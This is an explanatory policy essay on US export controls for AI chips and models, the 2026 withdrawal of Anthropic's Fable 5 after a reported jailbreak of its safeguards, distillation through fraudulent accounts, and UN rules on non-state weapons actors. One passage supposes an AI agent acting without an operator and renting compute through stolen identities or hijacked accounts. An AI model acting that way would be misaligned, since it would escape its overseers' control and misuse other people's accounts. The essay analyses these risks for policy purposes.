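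The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network displays. Large Chinese internet companies run such systems abroad, and the bureau does not consider them a comparable security threat. But the same chips can switch between running a recommender system and training a language model. A data centre that relies on the exemption will have to know what its customer is running, but cloud providers often promise not to inspect what their customers run.

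Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion to China. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Department can add countries to this list. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, so the rule pressures other states to police companies in their territory.

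The November rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control list entry for unpublished model weights. The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners would have bought chips almost freely, countries under arms embargo would have received almost none, and everyone else would have faced quotas. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so France and Germany would have had easier access than Poland or Portugal. Cassidy Levy's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that after the next administration gave up the rule in May 2025, officials turned instead to guidance on "red flags" that might reveal a diverted shipment.

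The new system is simpler for European companies, but it still restricts some of their business. A data centre in Frankfurt does not need a US licence merely because of its location, but it does need one to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company for AI training, even if German and EU law allow the rental.

American policy on chips for China is somewhat inconsistent. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2026 allows case-by-case review of sales of the H200, and of AMD's comparable MI325X, from the United States to China, but keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese firm might find it easier to get permission for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Officials may fear losing track of chips in third countries, but the distinction does little to limit the computing power available to Chinese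 companies.

### When the customer has no listed home country

The remote-access rule depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power. Both tests work well when the customer is a large Chinese AI company, which needs thousands of chips and has a known head office, but much less well for other customers.

Suppose a group of six people in an EU country wants to adapt an open-weight model for attacks on hospital networks, and rents 64 chips from a local cloud firm. The group has no headquarters in a listed country and uses less than a tenth of the threshold amount, so the cloud firm needs no licence. Sanctions law would forbid many providers from serving the group if a government had already named it as a terrorist organisation, but no government will have named a new group yet.

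A front company is a harder case for the provider. If a shell company in Singapore rents 2,000 H200s for a hidden parent in Shenzhen, the rule covers the deal. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot protect itself by refusing to ask questions. Nominee directors and several layers of ownership may still hide the parent from a provider that checks honestly. If the hidden owner is a criminal gang in Europe, however, the nationality test means that no licence is required for any number of chips, even when the provider knows who the owner is.

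An AI agent that rents computing capacity would normally do so through its operator's account, and the provider would apply the tests to the operator. An agent acting without an operator has no headquarters or parent company for the provider to check. It would have to use somebody's identity or a stolen account, and the provider's records would list that person or the account's owner as the customer. Criminals have hijacked cloud accounts for years to mine cryptocurrency, and the victims often found out from the bill. Identity checks required by law might reveal a false name, and the provider's security staff might notice the unusual use.

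None of this means the rule fails at its stated purpose, which the bureau described as stopping companies from the listed countries using American chips to train and run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. The rule is aimed at rival states and covers non-state actors mostly by accident.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Smugglers have moved enough chips to weaken even that policy. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1 million chips. Earlier estimates were lower. In 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand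 AI chips to China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

These figures are uncertain because smuggling is hidden and outsiders can only partly check a market research firm's methods. Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers, and they cover only detected shipments. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Warehouse workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The case confirms that chips are smuggled on a commercial scale.

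Some companies under suspicion operate quite openly. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, as Stan reported.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

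Even if the highest of these estimates is right, the trade mainly serves wealthy companies. It matters for smaller actors because it shows how well export controls can keep track of chips. If officials can lose track of several hundred thousand chips, each worth as much as a car, they are unlikely to notice the eight that a small group would need.

### What computing power costs

A modern data-centre chip such as the H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, less than half its theoretical maximum. In an hour it performs 3,600 times as many, or 1.44 × 10^18. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP therefore takes:

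10^24 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

A model at 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as many. Cloud firms have recently charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, depending on the provider and the length of the contract. The table uses $3, and a different price would change every row in proportion.

| Task | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model at 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 70 million | $210 million |
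| Train a model at 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 700,000 | $2.1 million |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model | 3 × 10^20 | 210 | $630 |
| Run a very large open-weight model for a month | varies with use | 5,840 | $17,500 |

The fine-tuning row is based on a model with 50 billion active parameters and a billion tokens of new text, about as much as 7,500 books. The last row is based on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 800 gigabytes and fit in the memory of one server with eight H200s, which costs $24 an hour to rent.

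These prices cover a single successful attempt. They leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which for a new model can cost more than the final run. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, the company used 2.8 million chip-hours for about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 850,000 chip-hours per 10^24, so the figure of 700,000 is a little optimistic. Fine-tuning is also less efficient in practice, but even ten times the estimated cost would be $6,300.

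A customer with 760 H200s, just inside the November threshold, could perform 10^24 operations in 38 days but would need more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold is low enough to obstruct a company that wants to train a leading model but far too high to affect fine-tuning, since eight H200s come to about 1% of it. Smaller open-weight models do not need a data centre. One with 30 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, takes up 15 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer.

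### The comparison with enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the best-known case for chip control as a defence against terrorists as well as rival states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

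They compare AI chips to the material that every nuclear bomb needs, which governments restricted to prevent proliferation because they could not make people forget how a bomb works. They argue that both take a rare and expensive industrial process to make, and that the amount of computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. Algorithms and data are intangible, so chips are the input that officials can physically find.

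Hendrycks and colleagues then describe a system for tracking every high-end chip. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could earn an exemption as long as they reported each resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, cameras that reveal tampering would confirm the chips were still there, and satellite images would help find undeclared sites. Owners would have to prove they had destroyed worn-out chips.

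Unlike uranium, chips could help enforce the controls on them. A chip can estimate its position from the time signals take to travel to and from several known places, accurately enough to establish which country it is in. Manufacturers could also design it to stop working unless it regularly receives a new cryptographic permission. They could limit which other chips it connects to, so that a smuggler could not easily assemble a large cluster. The paper presents these features as an imperfect supplement to export controls.

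Nvidia argued in August 2025 against built-in "kill switches" because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. By December it had developed optional software that lets data-centre operators check where their chips are. Location reports would help against bulk smuggling and seem much less dangerous than a remote shutdown. Requiring chips to have permission to run would give whichever government controlled the permissions power over data centres everywhere, including in Europe.

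The proposal also depends on cooperation between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. They similarly expect China to guard its chips, because no government gains when terrorists acquire dangerous capabilities. This reasoning is plausible for terrorist groups, but the United States currently uses chip controls against China, which gives Beijing a strong reason to treat any tracking system as part of the same campaign.

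A more basic difference is that a bomb uses up its uranium, while a trained model can be copied without limit. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, and each further bomb needs as much again. If one company spends $210 million training a model and publishes the weights, everyone else needs only enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and pair chip security with strict protection of the weights. Their system therefore works only for models whose weights have been neither leaked nor released by their developers.

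### Cheaper training, distillation and training over the internet

The computing power needed for a given capability also falls over time, whereas the physics of a bomb does not change. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years, and the price would drop from $210 million to $2.1 million even if chips became no cheaper. In a much-quoted example of low costs, DeepSeek said in September 2025 that the additional training that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000.

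Small actors may gain less from this trend than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the known improvements on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain, against an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the improvement it could account for appeared only at large scale. If this is right, better algorithms mostly help those who already have many chips. The R1 figure supports this, since the cheap step built on a base model that had cost about $5.6 million in computing time.

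Distillation gets around chip controls more directly. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The s1 model was made in January 2025 by training an existing open-weight model on 1,000 worked examples from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $21 at the price above, and s1 did well on competition mathematics. The method also works on an industrial scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, training a model with 50 billion active parameters on all of them would cost about $20,000. The main constraint is access to the stronger model, which chip controls do not affect. However, the student model must already be fairly capable, and it usually remains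 weaker than its teacher outside the areas the examples cover.

Developers can also spread one training run over many sites, so that no single building holds a suspicious number of chips. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange updates constantly, but newer methods require them to exchange far less data. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens across three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. In early 2026 the Covenant project trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, using about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is eight times as many, but only half of 10^24 and about one two-hundredth of 10^26. Participants used data-centre chips, which a tracking system could in principle locate. It is unclear whether the November rule would treat sites as "linked" if a customer joined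 them for one training run but their owners were unconnected.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case when an attacker needs many copies of a model at once. If a server with eight chips can run 100 agents at a time, an operation with 10,000 agents would need 800 chips and cost about $58,000 a day. A provider could hardly overlook a customer of that size, and chip tracking would make it harder to run the operation on undeclared hardware. Under the American rule, though, the provider would need a licence only if the customer or its parent company were headquartered in a listed country.

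## Restricting access to an AI model by nationality

From 12 to 30 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest AI models. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. This requirement was much stricter than the November 2026 chip rule, under which a data centre has to find out where its customer is headquartered.

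### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers scan its conversations for requests that could help a hacker and pass them to a weaker model.

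Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, executives from other companies gave similar warnings.

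Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said hours of attempts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model had failed. A source at the company said it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to either fix the flaw or pull the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

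### The letter and the law behind it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The department controls dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes a rule that binds every exporter. It can also privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports. This requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had mostly sent such letters about chips, and Nvidia received some as recently as 2025 over exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).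 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Early commentators had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed to the department's power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. But Mayer Brown found that the letter relied on two other provisions:

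- Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries.

Press reports also disagreed about whether Lutnick had given a reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter named foreign military intelligence as the feared user, but Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

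Neither provision fits the order well. On the first, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the act requires before it treats a technology as emerging (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026)). Kessler's point about "is informed" letters does not settle that question, because the question is about the statute. The second provision concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the bureau had used it to cover every foreign person worldwide.

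The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague is treated as exporting them to France.

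The deemed-export rule makes sense for an Anthropic researcher on a work visa who handles the model's weights. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. Ordinary users, however, send prompts and get answers without ever receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of technology. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The bureau's long-standing advice on cloud computing had also put remote use outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the bureau lacked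 that power.

The government could argue in reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop hacking tools. The second argument is better because the user actually receives the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for those answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole, including their help with recipes and tax returns.

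No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The November chip rule controls the chips themselves and does not address the question.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not require a licence for American users, but Anthropic cut them off because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

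An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes nationality. A French student in Boston may have an American card and phone number, and an American on holiday in Paris looks foreign because of their location. A passport check would not be enough either, because a lawful permanent resident of the United States holds a foreign passport but needs no licence.

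Users' nationality is even harder to check when the customer is a business. Many companies connect their own software to a model through an API, and the provider sees only the company's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for such connections in coding tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, any of which might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

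Small error rates also matter at this scale. Suppose a model has 100 million users, half of them foreign persons, and the provider's check is right 99% of the time. It would let in 500,000 people who need a licence and turn away 500,000 who do not. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and an individual who wilfully violates the act can face up to 20 years in prison. With the order already in force, switching everything off was the only safe way to comply. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since the shutdown made American customers feel the effects of the order, but the difficulty of screening users accurately was a real obstacle.

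### How serious the weakness was

The government had grounds for concern. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same capabilities. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable. Mayer Brown, although sceptical about the law, thought the public record gave some factual basis for the fear about foreign military intelligence. Tom's Hardware carried a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model.

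Anthropic replied, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few simple vulnerabilities, all previously known. It then tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a researcher who had reviewed the findings said Amazon's team had been asking questions that "normal defenders would ask AI".

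Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but other laboratories could repeat the tests, and the government does not appear to have published any technical findings that contradict them. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the company improved them.

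The tests show that this weakness gave an attacker very little, but the next one could be more harmful. Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much evidence should be needed to withdraw a model. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases.

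### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic had been in conflict with the Pentagon for months, after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

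In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures, calling them illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of the government's written justification, "The record is slim." But the ruling concerned different measures and does not establish why the Commerce Department acted.

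There is also evidence on the other side. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved, because the administration had asked it to. Anthropic, however, received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request. The motive remains unproven. Because the department published no criteria, outsiders cannot check whether it would have treated another company the same way.

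### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for "trusted partners" named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls on Fable 5 remained and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". In practice, access to Mythos 5 now depended on a person's employer, so an Indian engineer at a listed company could use it. Americans at unlisted companies had no access, even though no letter had required a licence for them.

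A third letter lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion LegalTech, lists the three commitments Anthropic made in return. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or provide for a hearing or an appeal.

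Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to have its own technical staff work with the testers.

### Nationality as a test of danger

Suppose Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality perfectly. The June letter would have applied to these users as follows.

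| User | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer in Toronto, repairing a hospital's software | Yes |
| An Indian safety researcher on a work visa at Anthropic | Yes |
| An American in Ohio, planning to extort a hospital | No |
| A permanent US resident, secretly working for a foreign intelligence service | No, unless Anthropic knew |
| An AI agent on a US company's account, working for its Paris office | Probably, if a foreign employee receives the answer |

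Nationality is weak evidence that someone is one of the users the government feared. Most Chinese intelligence officers are Chinese citizens, but they are a tiny fraction of the country's citizens, and an intelligence service can hire an American or steal an account. Thousands of fraudulent accounts were used to distil Claude, which suggests that an ordinary sign-up process would do little to stop a well-funded organisation. Nationality is an even worse guide to private criminals. The extortionist who used Claude in 2025 would have needed only American citizenship, or an American's login, to get past a nationality restriction.

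An AI agent has no nationality. Export law treats it as a tool, so the provider has to identify the person who receives the output. This becomes difficult when one company's agent passes part of a task to another company's agent, because the provider may be several steps away from that person. If an agent has no operator, there may be no foreign person for the licence requirement to apply to.

Foreign users also had alternatives. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, leading Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. An attacker could have switched to one of them in an afternoon, but a hospital or bank with strict supplier rules could not. This supports the argument by CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the order hurt defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. The order also increased European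 worries about depending on American models. The case for restricting Mythos 5 is stronger because it had no close substitute, but Anthropic was already limiting it to selected organisations.

### What the order could still achieve

The order took a model with a vast number of users offline in less than five hours, because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled or could cut off. If a future weakness in the safeguards gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, such a pause would protect people while the developer repaired it.

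It also gave the government leverage. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show powerful models to officials before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. After the Anthropic case, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't take part. More companies are likely to join as a result, although HSF Kramer reasonably asked how voluntary the system still was.

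Both effects occurred because Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, which the letter did not directly order. Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power to stop an American company from serving Americans, but the order had that result because Anthropic could not apply its nationality rule. If AI companies learn to verify their customers' identities, a similar order would cut off foreign users while everyone else kept access, including criminals who are American citizens.

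## What states must keep from armed groups and individuals, and what has already spread

In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the UN Security Council ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from anyone who lacks a state's authority. This is the main rule of international law on weapons and private actors, and unlike the June order against Anthropic, it applies regardless of citizenship. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds all UN members, including those that have not joined the weapons treaties.

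### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. This definition includes a rogue official who sells centrifuge designs as well as a terrorist who buys them, because neither acts under lawful state authority. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, noted that the text does not rely on a definition of "terrorist", a word whose meaning governments have argued over for decades.

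Every state has three duties:

- It must give no support of any kind to non-state actors who try to obtain or use these weapons.
- It must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use them. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and people who provide money.
- It must control related materials at home. This includes keeping accounts of them, guarding them, policing the border, and licensing exports, transit and re-export.

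Suppose a chemist orders ingredients for a nerve agent on behalf of a militant group. In a state that has carried out the resolution, the attempt is a crime, and so is knowingly paying for it. The supplier should already be keeping track of its stock and checking its buyers.

The resolution covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Missiles, rockets and unmanned systems count as means of delivery only if they are "specially designed" to carry such weapons. The resolution does not cover rifles, hacking tools or quadcopters that drop grenades.

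The Security Council's 1540 Committee monitors compliance. By October 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent it at least one report, according to its chair (2025), but a report does not prove that a state enforces anything. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control legislation, 22 years after the Council told every state to have effective export controls.

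The committee cannot punish a state. It collects reports, trains officials and passes requests for help to governments that have offered it. It received only five requests in the year from October 2024. Its mandate runs to the end of November 2032 (1540 Committee, 2025), and the committee must review implementation before December 2027. It is also short of people. In March 2026 the United States gave the committee's annual briefing as Council president because the Council had not yet appointed the year's chairs. Many members called for new experts to fill vacancies.

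The committee's experts record each state's laws on a standard form, which the committee last revised in 2017. South Korea suggested in August 2025 that the committee consider whether the form was still adequate, according to a United Nations meeting record. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes a project on AI and other new technology that British officials and academics began with the UN in September 2025.

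### Whether the text covers an AI system or its weights

The phrase "individual or entity" was presumably meant to cover people and organisations. On UN sanctions lists, an entity is a company, a bank, a charity or an armed group. But the definition does not require legal personality, and a terrorist cell has none, so a government could argue that an AI system acting on its own is also an entity without lawful authority.

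Winning that argument would achieve little, because states carry out the second duty through criminal law and a court cannot jail a program. Prosecutors would still have to look for the people who built, ran or paid for the system, who already count as individuals under the definition. The third duty is more useful here because it applies to the material. A laboratory supplier that checks its buyers should turn away an AI system using a false identity for the same reasons it would turn away a person.

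The third duty covers model weights only if they count as "related materials". These are materials, equipment and technology that could help someone develop, produce or use one of the weapons, and that are either "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on national control lists. No multilateral list names the weights of general-purpose models, and the United States has dropped its own entry for them. The resolution leaves open whether one state's list creates duties for others, but the natural reading is that each state's duties depend on its own list.

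A state could therefore bring weights within the resolution by listing them, if the model could contribute to such a weapon. It would then have to make sure developers accounted for and guarded them. This would suit a closed model on a company's servers, but would do nothing about a model whose weights have already been published.

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, goes further and argues that dual-use technologies seem to fall outside the resolution altogether, because its provisions concern applications with the specific purpose of spreading these weapons. That seems wrong, because the definition of related materials depends on listing and possible use, and many listed items are dual-use. Punzi's argument is stronger for delivery systems, where the words "specially designed" exclude general-purpose AI. Punzi wants the Council to widen the resolution to name AI, but any permanent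 member could veto that, whereas a government can amend its own control list without other states' agreement.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and the missing ban

Most weapons that armed groups use are conventional. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) covers eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and parts. A state party must refuse a transfer that would breach a UN arms embargo, or one that it knows would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports it must weigh the risks, including use of the arms for terrorism or organised crime, and refuse if it finds an "overriding" risk.

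The treaty deals with armed groups mainly through its article on diversion. *Preventing Diversion* (Marsh, 2019) defines diversion as the movement of arms from authorised to unauthorised possession or use. An exporting state must assess this risk before it approves a sale. It can examine the parties, demand more documents or refuse the sale. If it later finds that someone has diverted the arms, it must take appropriate measures, such as warning the states affected.

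These duties are binding, but they leave states discretion in how to meet them. The Arms Trade Treaty's *Possible Measures to Prevent and Address Diversion* lists steps from which governments may choose those that are relevant and feasible. An embargo makes the duty stricter. Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out that UN embargoes generally forbid indirect as well as direct transfers. A state that sells rifles to an army known to pass them to an embargoed militia may therefore be breaking the treaty's outright prohibition.

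Reporting under the treaty is uneven. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation from the treaty's secretariat, counts 94 initial reports, 23 of them not public, although 116 of the 118 parties were due to have sent one. Only 61% of the parties that owed an annual report for 2025 had submitted it by late August 2026.

The Arms Trade Treaty does not expressly ban sales to non-state groups, although many governments wanted it to. *Prohibiting Arms Transfers to Non-State Actors and the Arms Trade Treaty* (Holtom, 2023), which dates from before the 2012 negotiations, lists Brazil, China, India, Cuba, Nigeria and the African Group among the supporters of a ban. It identifies two obstacles. Governments had not agreed on a definition of a non-state actor, and one indicative list ranged from rebels and warlords to museums and sports shooters. The United States also objected that arms transfers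 are a sovereign decision and that blanket prohibitions on them are inappropriate.

In 1998 Canada tried to avoid the problem of defining a non-state actor by proposing to define a *state* actor instead and ban transfers of military small arms to everyone else. Several states and campaign groups opposed this because it would have ruled out arming people against a repressive government, even as a last resort. That December, EU members adopted a weaker version of the idea, pledging to build support for supplying small arms only to governments.

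The argument returned when states voted on the treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the final conference in March 2013. Woolcott's *Arms Trade Treaty* recounts that supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and complained that the treaty lacked a clause on non-state entities, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Warns It May Not Sign Landmark UN Arms Treaty* (2013). India also abstained, having asked for language on "terrorists and other unauthorised and unlawful non-State actors", The Hindu reported. A year later Russia was arming separatists in eastern Ukraine, so its support for a clause would not have guaranteed its compliance.

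A party may therefore arm a rebel group without breaking the treaty, if no embargo applies and it finds no overriding risk. Doing so may still break other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. An express ban would have missed a large part of the problem, because export licensing does not cover weapons stolen within a country. Holtom cites research that groups fighting in civil wars rely heavily on domestic sources, especially poorly guarded government stores.

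### Private persons under the chemical and biological conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapon. Only states can join them, so the bans apply to private people through national law. Article VII of the chemical convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and to punish its own citizens who do so abroad. Article IV of the biological convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned activities within its jurisdiction, but does not specify that it must use criminal law.

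In March 1995 the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but had not yet ratified it. Its parliament passed laws against sarin and other chemical weapons only in the weeks after the attack.

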